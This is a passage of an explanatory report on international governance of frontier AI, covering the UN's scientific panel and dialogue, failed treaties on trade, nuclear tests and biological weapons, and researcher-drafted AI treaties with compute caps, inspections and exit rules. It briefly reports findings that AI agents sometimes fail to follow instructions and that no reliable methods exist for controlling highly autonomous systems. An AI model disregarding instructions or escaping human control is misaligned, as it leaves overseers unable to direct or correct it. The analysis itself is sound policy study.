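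The Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August 2025 without a vote. Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, Iraq's delegate said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but still wanted robust help building AI capacity. Denmark's delegate said the European Union had put the panel's scientific independence first, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The two groups wanted the new bodies for different reasons but could support the same text, much as Ury had argued about Egypt and Israel.

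The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the rules for the UN panel on AI. The panel has forty members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they must publish one summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which means they may assess the options but not tell governments which to choose. They can add shorter briefs on particular themes. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

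Unlike the climate panel, the AI panel does not need governments to approve its text. This lets the scientists work faster and write more freely, but no government has endorsed their conclusions. The panel's co-chairs report to the Assembly up to twice a year and listen to governments' views.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke described a "fragile equilibrium" between governments, which need assessments that take account of politics, and scientists, who need freedom from political influence to be credible. Oweke had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. The climate panel gives governments more control of the text than the AI panel does. The AI panel's founders instead accepted the risk that a government will ignore a report it had no part in approving.

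### The American objection

Guterres had to find members through an open call and recommend a list of forty for the Assembly to appoint. There were more than 2,600 candidates. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, UN staff could not serve, and candidates had to disclose any conflicts of interest. According to IISD, the list included two Americans, two Germans, and experts from Iran, Israel and Russia.

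The United States had let the August resolution pass without a vote, but in February 2026 it asked for a recorded vote on the appointments, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reported. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations. The other 72 of the 193 members did not record a position. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that there had been a vote.

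The panel started work anyway, with its two American members. The Assembly could appoint scientists over the objection of the country with the most important AI companies because the scientists needed nothing from the American government that it could easily refuse. An agency whose inspectors had to enter American data centres could not have started work over the same objection. The 117 votes show wide support for an assessment of AI, but they do not show support for an agency.

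### The first report and the Geneva dialogue

The UN panel on AI first met in early March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Its first comprehensive assessment is due in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. The climate panel took about two years to complete its first assessment.

The UN AI panel's report covers seven fields, from the science of AI to the economy, security and child safety. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, the panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, would follow their instructions, and growing evidence of cases in which they did not. It also found that people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It cited estimates that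 the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent.

These findings come close to the advisory body's first threshold, the prospect of systems that nobody could control. A government that wanted an agency could fairly quote them, though another could reply that a lack of reliable methods is not yet a loss of control. The panel cannot settle the argument by recommending an agency, because its reports must be non-prescriptive.

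The panel also said that governments need evidence to govern AI well, but that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Climate negotiators faced the same problem for decades. For frontier AI, an annual report may describe models that companies have already replaced. Guterres, who is free to make recommendations, told governments at the launch not to wait (United Nations, 2026).

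The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Governments, companies, civil society and individuals had sent more than 1,500 written submissions, and the programme included safe AI, human rights and the gap between rich and poor countries (United Nations, 2026). Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the meeting, told UN News beforehand that frontier developers were concentrated in the United States and China, which left other countries "with a lot of questions" (*Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'*).

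Under the resolution, the co-chairs of each dialogue write a summary on their own authority, so governments did not have to agree on a text in Geneva. This made it easier for governments to attend and speak openly, but it also means their attendance is weak evidence of what they would sign. The next dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, comes somewhat closer to prenegotiation because its co-chairs must consult governments on common priorities.

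Governments have also worked together through their own technical institutes. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes without a treaty. The members included the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members' experts compare methods for testing advanced models and run joint tests, such as how a model behaves in different languages or when it acts as an agent. This work can give governments a common way to measure risk, which an inspection agency would need, but members can ignore the results or leave the network.

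### What a body without a treaty lacks

The most obvious gap is access to evidence. The AI panel's task is to assess existing research, and neither the panel nor the Assembly can order a company to provide more. Climate scientists could measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, but much of the best evidence about frontier models, such as internal test results and incident records, belongs to the developers. The institutes can test models that companies choose to share or that national law makes available, but none of these bodies can send an inspector into a data centre against its owner's wishes.

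The UN panel's funding is also less secure than CERN's. The Assembly told the UN Secretariat to support the panel and the dialogue from existing resources and encouraged voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations. CERN could not force governments to pay either, but its convention set each member's share, suspended the vote of a state that fell too far behind with its payments, and let two-thirds of the members expel one that broke its obligations.

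A resolution is also easier to undo than a treaty. This was one of the objections in 1951 to creating a criminal court by resolution. The danger is smaller for a scientific panel, which has no prisoners or cases, but its members cannot plan far ahead. The Assembly may reconsider the terms of the panel and the dialogue during a review in its 2027–2028 session.

These bodies can build experience. CERN's engineers had worked together for two years before the convention took effect, and many of the provisional leaders later ran its divisions. Forty scientists who have learned to write a joint report, or testers who trust each other's measurements, could be just as useful to a future AI agency. They could also help governments judge which promises an agency could verify.

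The instructions that governments gave at the start partly determine whether that experience ever reaches a treaty body. The 1952 agreement obliged CERN's provisional council to submit a draft convention, and the 1988 resolution asked the climate panel for elements of one. The AI panel and the dialogue have no comparable task, so they could do useful work for years without bringing governments any nearer to deciding whether to negotiate.

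## Negotiated texts that leading states refused: trade, nuclear tests and biological weapons

CERN and the two UN panels could start without a treaty in force partly because they required little of governments. Negotiators asked for much more in three other cases: a world trade organisation in the 1940s, and a nuclear test ban and checks on biological research in the 1990s. The United States supported the start of all three negotiations but never became a party to any of the texts. Governments had given negotiating mandates and sent delegations for years, which is near the top of the ladder of state interest. The cases therefore help show whether strong initial interest is enough.

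### A charter for world trade

Cordell Hull, an American congressman who believed that trade barriers helped cause wars, proposed a permanent international trade congress in 1916. He became secretary of state in 1933. British officials later supplied much of the design, according to Toye's *The International Trade Organization*. They expected Britain to be poor after the war and wanted to write safeguards for it into the rules. By the end of 1945 the two governments had agreed on joint proposals. Britain was under some pressure to agree, since accepting the proposals was a condition of an American loan of $3.75 billion.

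American officials turned the proposals into a draft charter. Eighteen countries discussed it in London in 1946, twenty-three in Geneva in 1947, and fifty-six in Havana from November 1947 to March 1948. As the talks grew, poorer countries gained influence. They wanted to protect new industries with import quotas, and in London the Americans agreed that a country could do so with the organisation's permission. In Havana, where poorer countries were in the majority, they rejected the requirement for permission. The Americans then offered them a take-it-or-leave-it package, under which the organisation would approve many quotas automatically. The Americans also gave up their demand for weighted voting and accepted rules on foreign investment that American companies considered too weak.

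Fifty-three countries signed the conference's final act. Argentina and Poland declined, and Turkey's delegation was still waiting for instructions, according to *International Trade Organization*, a journal's record of the conference. Signing committed delegations only to submit the charter to their governments.

### How the charter lost Congress

Truman (1949) called the charter an essential step in American foreign policy and asked Congress to authorise membership. By then Will Clayton, who had led the delegation in Havana, and most of the charter's other champions had left the State Department. Protectionists saw the organisation as a threat to American sovereignty. The National Association of Manufacturers and other business groups favoured freer trade but thought the charter's exceptions gave governments too much room to intervene. Some trade unions also opposed it. The Korean War then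 took up Congress's time, and in December 1950 the administration announced that it would stop seeking approval.

The concessions that won signatures in Havana thus helped to defeat the charter in Washington. Clayton's deputy, Clair Wilcox, told a private meeting in 1948 that the charter was one-sided in America's favour, because it restricted practices that other countries used and the United States had no plans to adopt. He could not answer the charter's critics this way in public while those countries were still deciding whether to ratify.

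Graz offers a different explanation, that countries disagreed about the right balance between markets and state intervention. But this fits with Toye's account, because the negotiators had written exceptions into the text instead of resolving their disagreement, and many of the American opponents were attacking those exceptions.

The charter could have entered into force without the United States, because it required acceptance by a majority of the signatories and did not name any country that had to be among them. But US participation was indispensable in practice, and the other signatories waited for Congress. Britain announced in February 1951 that it would not ratify, and *Trade Charter Discarded* (1951), an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, said that without the United States the organisation "could have no real meaning".

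Negotiators could have learned more about Congress before they went to Havana. Republicans won control of it in November 1946, and during the Geneva talks both houses passed a bill to restrict wool imports, the House by 151 votes to 65. Australia, a large wool exporter, threatened to walk out. *Creating a Multilateral Trading System*, a history of American trade policy, recounts that Truman saved the talks by vetoing the bill and approving a cut in the wool tariff.

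An earlier test of support in Congress would have missed other problems. Nobody could have asked Congress about the Havana exceptions in 1945, because they had not been written yet. Party control was not a reliable guide to support either. The Democrats regained control of Congress in 1948, but Truman's administration still hesitated to test the charter there.

### The temporary agreement that replaced it

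The twenty-three countries in Geneva had also negotiated tariff cuts. They made 123 agreements covering 45,000 items, which accounted for about half the value of world trade. They combined these cuts with a set of trade rules in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which was meant to apply provisionally until the new organisation was ready.

Truman put the American cuts into effect by executive order on 1 January 1948. He could do this because a 1934 law, since renewed, let the president lower tariffs through trade agreements without returning to Congress each time. *Creating a Multilateral Trading System* suggests that the Republican Congress might have rejected the cuts if they had required a vote.

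When the charter failed, governments kept using the General Agreement. This provisional arrangement was the basis of world trade rules for forty-seven years, until the World Trade Organization took over in 1995 and made the agreement's rules part of its own.

The General Agreement did only part of the work planned for the International Trade Organization. The organisation's charter had also dealt with employment, cartels and agreements on the price of raw materials. It let countries take disputes to the International Court of Justice for a binding decision, whereas a country that lost a dispute under the General Agreement could easily ignore the result. Poorer countries had less reason to join the General Agreement, because in the 1950s its members concentrated on tariffs on industrial goods, which many poorer countries did not yet make. Toye thinks the organisation might have attracted more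 of these countries, but he accepts that nobody can say how the charter would have worked.

The General Agreement survived because it needed no new approval in Washington. Governments could make similar agreements on AI where they already have the legal power to keep their promises, such as an agreement to share the results of tests that their own institutes run.

### A test ban that needs forty-four ratifications

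A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but the nuclear powers went on testing underground. A wider ban would be hard to verify, because an underground explosion can look like an earthquake. From 1976 an international group of seismologists, the Group of Scientific Experts, worked in Geneva on ways to exchange and compare earthquake data. It ran large trials before negotiations on a complete ban began in 1994. The group's work made a treaty easier to verify, but for most of those years governments had no mandate to negotiate one.

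The test-ban talks took place in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva that decides by consensus. They ended without agreement on 9 August 1996, according to *30 years later* (2026), an account by IPPNW, a doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons. India had rejected the text, mainly because it did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm by a fixed date. Supporters took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September.

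The vote bypassed India's objection, but India could still block the treaty because it is one of the forty-four listed states that must ratify it. The treaty would take effect 180 days after the last of them ratifies it, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group.

By July 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, as Persico (2026), in *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*, reported. Nine of the forty-four were still missing on 1 September, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026):

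| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Signed but not ratified | United States, China, Iran, Egypt, Israel |
| Neither signed nor ratified | India, Pakistan, North Korea |
| Ratified, then revoked its ratification in 2023 | Russia |

Eight of the required states had yet to ratify before Russia withdrew its ratification. So when a treaty needs particular named states to ratify it, even one that has already done so can still block it by withdrawing, until the last of them ratifies.

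The test ban treaty, like the trade charter, failed to win domestic approval in the United States. President Clinton signed it in 1996, but the Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Under the treaty's entry-into-force rule, the American refusal kept it from taking effect for any state. Under the Rome Statute's rule of sixty ratifications, it would have taken effect years ago for the states that ratified it.

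One argument for the stricter rule is that a ban without India, Pakistan and North Korea would have left out the only countries that have tested since the treaty opened for signature. Another is that countries may be unwilling to give up testing while a rival remains free to continue. But the rule has not stopped those three from testing, and it gives states a reason to wait for each other. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group that supports the treaty, expected China to ratify if the United States did. Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban organisation, has suggested that China, Russia and the United States ratify together. If they did, the treaty would still need six more ratifications to take effect.

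Asking states early about their interest would have misled negotiators about India, which in 1993 joined the United States in sponsoring the General Assembly resolution that called for test-ban talks. By June 1996 India had announced that it would not sign, but the negotiators still put it on the list of states that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. They knew about the problem and accepted it, so a better check of India's interest at that point would not have changed much. Nobody could have known in 1993 how a US Senate elected later would vote.

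### Monitoring without a treaty in force

The treaty's signatories set up a preparatory commission in 1996 to get the verification system ready. It was meant to be temporary but has operated for almost thirty years.

It already runs a worldwide monitoring network, which is still being built, with four kinds of station. Seismic stations record shock waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations listen for sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low sounds in the air. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles, which can help show that an explosion was nuclear. Floyd said in April 2026 that the network could detect even a relatively small nuclear explosion anywhere in the world, according to WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, but the equipment he described is already operating.

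The commission cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site, because the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. Inspectors could help settle an accusation about a very small explosion that distant instruments might miss, and this has become more important. The US State Department has expressed concern about Russian and Chinese activities since 2019, and in late 2025 President Trump accused both countries of testing, which they deny. Trump also said he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis", and Russia said it would test only if the United States did so first.

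The commission is preparing for inspections anyway. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* reported plans for a field exercise in Namibia in late 2026. It also reported that the commission's budget does not rise with inflation and that some members are behind on their payments. Even so, the commission's funding is unusual, because states that have only signed a treaty rarely pay for an organisation of this size.

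Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty and fewer than a dozen afterwards. Several nuclear powers had stopped testing before 1996, so the treaty explains only part of the change. The network has probably helped by making a secret test of any size very risky.

An AI treaty could also create a commission that starts work early, but the commission might have much less to observe. Stations abroad can record a nuclear explosion without the testing country's permission. An AI commission, like the UN panel, would depend on what developers chose to share.

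### A biological weapons mandate with conflicting aims

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, but it had no system for checking whether members obeyed. A member that suspected another of breaking the treaty could consult that member or ask the Security Council to investigate. Wasil and colleagues note that the Soviet Union secretly ran a weapons programme until defectors exposed it.

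In 1991 several governments wanted to negotiate a further agreement on compliance. The United States blocked this, arguing that an international body could not verify the ban, and agreed only to a technical study by government experts. In *The BWC Protocol*, Ward (2004) described the study as vague and inconclusive, but useful to supporters of a treaty who were waiting for American policy to change. Ward was deputy head of the American delegation to the later talks until February 2001.

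The policy changed after Clinton's election in 1992. His administration also doubted that anyone could fully verify the ban, but it thought greater openness would deter some cheating. In September 1994 the convention's members agreed by consensus on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol, a treaty added to an existing one. Every group got something into the mandate:

| Part of the mandate | Main supporters | What they sought in the talks, according to Ward |
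|---|---|---|
| Compliance and confidence-building measures | Western countries | Declarations of biological facilities, visits and investigations |
| Definitions and objective criteria | Russia | Fixed amounts of germs and toxins that a facility could hold without suspicion |
| Peaceful cooperation | Non-Aligned Movement | Aid for laboratories and fewer export controls |

Ward, who negotiated on the opposing side, believed that Russia wanted its definitions to protect an illegal programme and that Iran wanted easier access to equipment for one. The proposals do not prove either suspicion, but the one about Russia was reasonable because its president had admitted in 1992 to a past weapons programme. The developing countries' demands had a legal basis, since the convention promises the exchange of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes.

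Ury had argued that parties can sign the same text for different reasons. That works when each can have what it wants. Here, Western governments relied on export controls to keep equipment away from suspected weapons programmes, but some of the other governments wanted a protocol that would abolish those controls.

### Why the United States refused in 2001

After six years the negotiators had a draft of 343 pages, full of brackets around disputed text. In March 2001 their chairman, Tibor Toth, proposed a compromise text of 218 pages. The same technique had worked at the Rome conference three years earlier, but that conference could vote, while Toth needed every government to agree. In May a group that included China, Iran and Pakistan asked to go back to the old draft.

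On 25 July Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the meeting that his government could not support the text "even with changes". International Information Programs' *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) reprints his speech, in which he gave several reasons:

- **Inspections would find little.** Few plants can make the ingredients of chemical weapons, and they are easy to recognise. Almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands. Inspectors would visit a small sample, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat.
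- **Visits could expose secrets.** They might reveal companies' production methods or details of the American programme to defend against biological attack, which Mahley said was the largest that any participant had described.
- **Export controls were at risk.** Some governments wanted members to dissolve existing controls once the protocol took effect.
- **The Senate might not approve.** The draft lacked conditions that the United States had said it needed for ratification.

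The first reason is relevant to AI. The large data centres used for training are fairly easy to find, like chemical plants, but people can copy a finished model and run it elsewhere, and inspectors might find the copies as hard to track as samples of bacteria. Wasil and colleagues conclude from the second reason that governments will probably accept openness about AI only in proportion to the danger they see.

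The protocol lost American support after George W. Bush became president in January 2001, but it is less clear that the change of government caused the loss. Mahley said the American concerns dated from 1995, and Ward argued that Russia, China and Iran would have blocked the text anyway. Both men represented the government being blamed. Mahley also acknowledged that other delegations had found the text good enough, and Ward conceded that divisions within the Clinton administration had kept the United States from leading the talks. Chairmen's compromises had saved the chemical weapons and test-ban negotiations despite late objections. With firm American support, the protocol might have had a chance, though the consensus rule made that chance small.

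The refusal ended further talks as well as the draft. At a conference in December 2001, the United States proposed ending the negotiating process, and the meeting was suspended on its last day (Brugger, *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*).

Measuring American interest would have shown opposition in 1991 and support in 1994. Neither result would have predicted the decision of 2001, because a government's interest can change at the next election, and these talks lasted longer than a presidential term. The conflict over export controls was easier to foresee, since both sides had written their aims into the mandate. Detecting it would have required asking governments what they wanted the protocol to do and which demands from others they would refuse, because counting how many favoured talks would have shown only agreement.

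The convention still has no inspectors. In November 2026, Khotcholava argued in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures would also have to cover threats to agriculture and risks made worse by AI. Negotiators would then have even more to agree on than they had in 1994.

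## Institutions and draft treaties proposed by researchers and campaigners

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have designed dozens of international bodies for frontier AI, and a few have written treaty articles. Most of this drafting has happened without a mandate from governments, whereas governments agreed on a mandate for the biological weapons protocol before negotiators wrote it. The AI drafts are often detailed about limits and inspections, but much less so about why governments would sign.

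### Five jobs for an international body

*International AI Institutions*, a 2023 review by Maas and Villalobos, sorted the early proposals into seven models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a review by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues from the same year, described four bodies that could divide the work. Most proposals give a body one or more of five jobs: assessing the science, setting standards, verifying limits, running joint research and sharing benefits. Maas and Villalobos also included bodies that would respond to emergencies.

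Ho and colleagues suggested a Commission on Frontier AI to assess the science and help experts agree on opportunities and risks. In 2018 France and Canada had planned a similar panel, modelled on the climate panel, and their plan later became the Global Partnership on AI. Critics doubted that this design would work for AI, partly because countries had carried out almost twenty years of joint climate assessments before they created the climate panel. The UN panel on AI and the *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government commissioned, now each do much of the work proposed for the commission. Thirty-three countries contributed to the report's January 2025 edition, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025).

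Ho and colleagues proposed an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set standards and help countries apply them, and might later monitor compliance. Robert Trager, one of Ho's co-authors, and others proposed a version that would certify countries instead of companies. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries, giving those countries a commercial reason to join.

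Proposals for joint research differ most in ambition. The AI Safety Project in Ho's review would bring leading researchers together to work on safety. Tolga Bilge's *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation* would reserve the largest permitted models for a single joint laboratory and ban anything larger. Ho and colleagues also suggested a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would share benefits by giving more countries access to advanced systems.

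Since those reviews, researchers have worked out how inspectors could check limits, what an organisation would cost and how an agreement might end. Maas and Villalobos have themselves recommended a framework convention, with a list of future protocols and a timetable for negotiating them. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others have suggested nine such protocols.

### Bans on the largest training runs

Most draft treaties that limit AI base the limit on the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, but computation is fairly easy to measure and tends to rise with ability. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

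*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed that members regulate AI systems above 10²¹ operations and prohibit those above 10²⁴. The prohibition covered use and possession as well as development, so members would have had to withdraw GPT-4, which was already on the market at about twenty times the limit. By comparison, the European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to models above 10²⁵ operations but does not ban them.

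Under Miotti's treaty, members would report where they kept large concentrations of AI chips, rehearse stopping a dangerous training run and set up a hotline between leaders. They would take suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. They would also promise to negotiate an enforcement agency later. That agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

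The treaty would enter into force sixty days after two states had ratified it. Two countries with no AI developers could therefore bring it into force, but it would restrict nothing important until the indispensable states joined.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is far more detailed. It aims to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and large modifications of existing models, though people could keep using those models. Members would report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency, which could monitor a run and order a pause.

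Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, members would have to move almost all sizeable groups of AI chips to declared sites open to inspection. The rule would apply to any group with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s, a common type of AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and could complete a run of 10²² operations in about a week. At that speed, a run of 10²⁴ would take nearly two years, so a single group small enough to go unmonitored would be too slow to break the ban in practice.

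The agency would have a conference of all members, a technical secretariat and an executive council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the Security Council would always have seats on the executive council but no veto. If a majority of the executive council approved an inspection of a suspected site, the country concerned would have twenty-four hours to let the inspectors in.

Under the draft's most drastic article, any member could, as a last resort, sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities in a country that goes ahead anyway, even one that had never joined. The attacking member would have to explain its aims publicly and stop once the threat had ended, and the council would review the action, possibly only afterwards. A treaty cannot take away a non-member's right not to be attacked, so the draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. Lawyers have long disagreed about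 whether that right covers threats that have not yet materialised.

The drafters call their text an illustrative example and write that they are "not well-versed in international law". They say many of its numbers are guesses, and they expect governments would divide the subject among several treaties, as happened with nuclear weapons.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research. People could keep using today's safe applications.

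### Conditional limits

Scholefield and colleagues proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, written as a list of provisions rather than a full set of articles. National AI safety institutes would set a computing threshold and test every model above it, including military ones, at intervals during development. The government concerned would have to pause a model's development only if the institutes judged that the model posed an unacceptable risk. Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used.

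The treaty's effect would depend on how strictly the institutes interpret the condition that they "should be convinced" a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. Britain's institute has acknowledged that current tests cannot certify a system as safe, so a strict institute might never approve a large model, while a lenient one might approve every model. Institutes may also be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country. China and the United States would then have to accept each other's results for those tests.

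Belfield proposed an International AI Agency that would develop safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries benefit from AI. It would grow in five stages: national institutes would test new models, share their methods, agree on safeguards at the AI summits, begin monitoring compliance and finally try out inspections of data centres. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would enforce the agency's standards by refusing to sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that failed to meet them.

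Belfield thought this could work because few companies make the necessary equipment. Many steps in advanced chip production have only one to three suppliers, whereas each type of export-controlled sensitive nuclear good has between six and fifty-nine manufacturers. The chip suppliers are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so only a few governments would have to take part at first. Chips also become outdated quickly, which makes them hard to stockpile.

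He acknowledged that the agreement would encourage smuggling, divide countries into those with and without access, and possibly antagonise China. But he argued that American export controls already had these effects, and that his plan would at least offer excluded countries a way to regain access.

### How a limit would end

A government that agrees to stop training larger models will want to know when it can start again. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at earlier arms control and environmental treaties. None of them set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mainly set out how a single dissatisfied member could leave.

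Finke assumed that the NATO countries and China had agreed to a cap on training, then compared several conditions for raising it. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies could spend the last months preparing to race ahead. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, though governments might not accept its verdict. Members could also wait until AI had caused no serious incidents for some time, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause one.

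Finke recommended a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Governments would therefore not be bound indefinitely, but a member that wanted the cap to end would have a reason to reject every proposal.

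A member could leave earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its interests. Finke chose this period because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months to construct. If a country outside the agreement suddenly obtained enough chips to compete, members would have time to respond before that country could finish a data centre.

The annotated treaty has no end date and is much harder to leave. A departing country would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its larger groups of AI chips under supervision. Even then, the remaining members could attack its facilities if it seemed to be developing superintelligence. These terms would make it harder for a member to leave and race ahead, but would also make governments more reluctant to join.

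| Proposal | What triggers controls | Members | Funding | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap treaty, 2023 | Regulation above 10²¹ operations, ban above 10²⁴ | Open to all states | No provision | Sixty days after two ratifications |
| Annotated treaty, 2025 | Reporting above 10²² operations, ban above 10²⁴ | Open to all states | Compulsory contributions on a scale derived from the UN's, plus voluntary ones | No number of ratifications in its closing articles |
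| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, 2025 | Tests above a threshold set by the institutes, pause if they find unacceptable risk | Must include the United States and China | Not specified | Not specified |
| International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement, 2024 | Failure to meet the agency's standards | Probably American allies first, without China | Not specified for the agency | Gradual growth from existing institutes and summits |
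| Five-year cap, 2026 | Training above an agreed cap | Assumed to be NATO countries and China | Not specified | Not specified |

### What an AI organisation would cost

Only one of the five proposals includes a way to pay for its institution. In *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, Curl (2024) complained that designers often neglected funding. He looked at the budgets of twenty existing organisations and estimated what an AI organisation would cost each year, depending on its job. He also considered which problems more money would not solve.

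| Job | Estimated cost per year | Problems besides a shortage of money |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | $5 million to $50 million | Forecasts about AI are uncertain and subjective |
| Political coordination | $50 million to $500 million | Governments may not want to give up decisions |
| Enforcing standards | $50 million to $500 million | Countries that control the chip supply can act without the organisation |
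| Managing crises | $100 million to $1 billion | Each kind of crisis needs its own expertise |
| Joint research | $1 billion to $10 billion | Companies compete for the same chips and researchers |
| Sharing benefits | $1 billion to $10 billion | Companies guard their models, and some regions lack reliable internet access |

The ranges are wide because the organisations Curl examined differ so much. The climate panel spends about $10 million a year, while governments spend $3 billion on the International Space Station. His figure for enforcement may be too low for the agency in the annotated treaty, which would have to track chips around the world and monitor how people used them.

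Curl wanted compulsory contributions to cover an organisation's essential work. More than 75 per cent of the World Health Organization's budget came from voluntary contributions, which donors can withdraw. An AI organisation would be especially vulnerable because almost any important decision could upset the United States or China. The annotated treaty formally meets Curl's standard, since only research and assistance would rely on voluntary contributions. But its compulsory contributions would follow the UN scale, which is based largely on national income, so the United States and China would pay the largest shares, and either could cause a crisis by paying late.

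He also suggested linking each country's contribution to what it gains from membership. The UN shipping agency, for example, charges members according to the size of their merchant fleets. An AI agency might charge by the computing power in each country, but it would then rely even more on money from the countries it most needed to inspect.

Fees could give an organisation some independence. Curl estimated that it could raise about $10 million a year if governments required some forty-five leading AI companies to pay roughly $200,000 each for an audit. This would pay for a small scientific panel, but it is a fifth of his lowest estimate of what an organisation that enforces standards would cost.

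### Verification, speed and concentrated power

Much like Backovsky and Bryson, Belfield answered the objection that software is too easy to hide by arguing that training depends on physical chips and data centres. He suggested that inspectors check randomly chosen chips for signs that someone had tampered with monitoring devices, without seeing what the company was computing. This could ease the fear of losing trade secrets, which contributed to the failure of the biological weapons protocol.

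His reply depends on frontier AI continuing to need huge data centres. He conceded that his proposals would be much less attractive if developers found ways to train powerful models with less computation or to spread the work across many sites. Besides large training runs, the annotated treaty would ban some research into more efficient methods to address this risk. Such research is much harder to detect than a data centre, so the drafters rely partly on whistleblowers and would require members to offer them asylum. They admit that enforcement could become much harder if a new kind of AI needed fewer chips.

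The technical basis for the proposed thresholds is unsettled. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for international agreements would start regulating models at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Miotti would have members review the ban's threshold at least once a year to keep up with better training methods, but some researchers think reviews may be necessary every couple of months.

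The annotated treaty has the fastest procedure for changing a threshold. If delay would be a security risk, the head of the agency could change a threshold immediately, and the change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it. This would let one official outlaw an activity worldwide for a month. The drafters acknowledge that leaders may hesitate to give technical experts so much power, but they doubt that diplomats could settle complicated technical questions quickly enough.

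They also worry that governments may not trust an agency to stay independent of its most powerful members. As an alternative, they suggest that the agency set the limits while countries check each other's compliance, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their nuclear arms treaties. The two leading AI powers could also begin with a treaty of their own and bring in other countries later. Either change would reduce the agency's power, but a two-country treaty would also give other countries no say in the original rules.

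Some researchers think a treaty is unrealistic in the near future because negotiations are slow. Scholefield and colleagues replied that governments could begin some of the work immediately by requiring security audits and reports from cloud companies. Belfield also wanted to start with existing institutions, but he warned that completing his plan could take "years or decades". By then, developers might already have built the systems he wanted an agency to supervise.

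### Why governments would agree

Miotti cited warnings from AI researchers and company leaders, and hoped that world leaders would find his treaty a useful template. He did not explain how these leaders would come to want a ban. The annotated treaty is explicitly written for a world in which governments have already recognised the danger. Its drafters expect leaders who understand the threat to be willing to act, but the text offers little to an unconvinced government. Scher and colleagues said that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist, and hoped to guide research and policy in the meantime.

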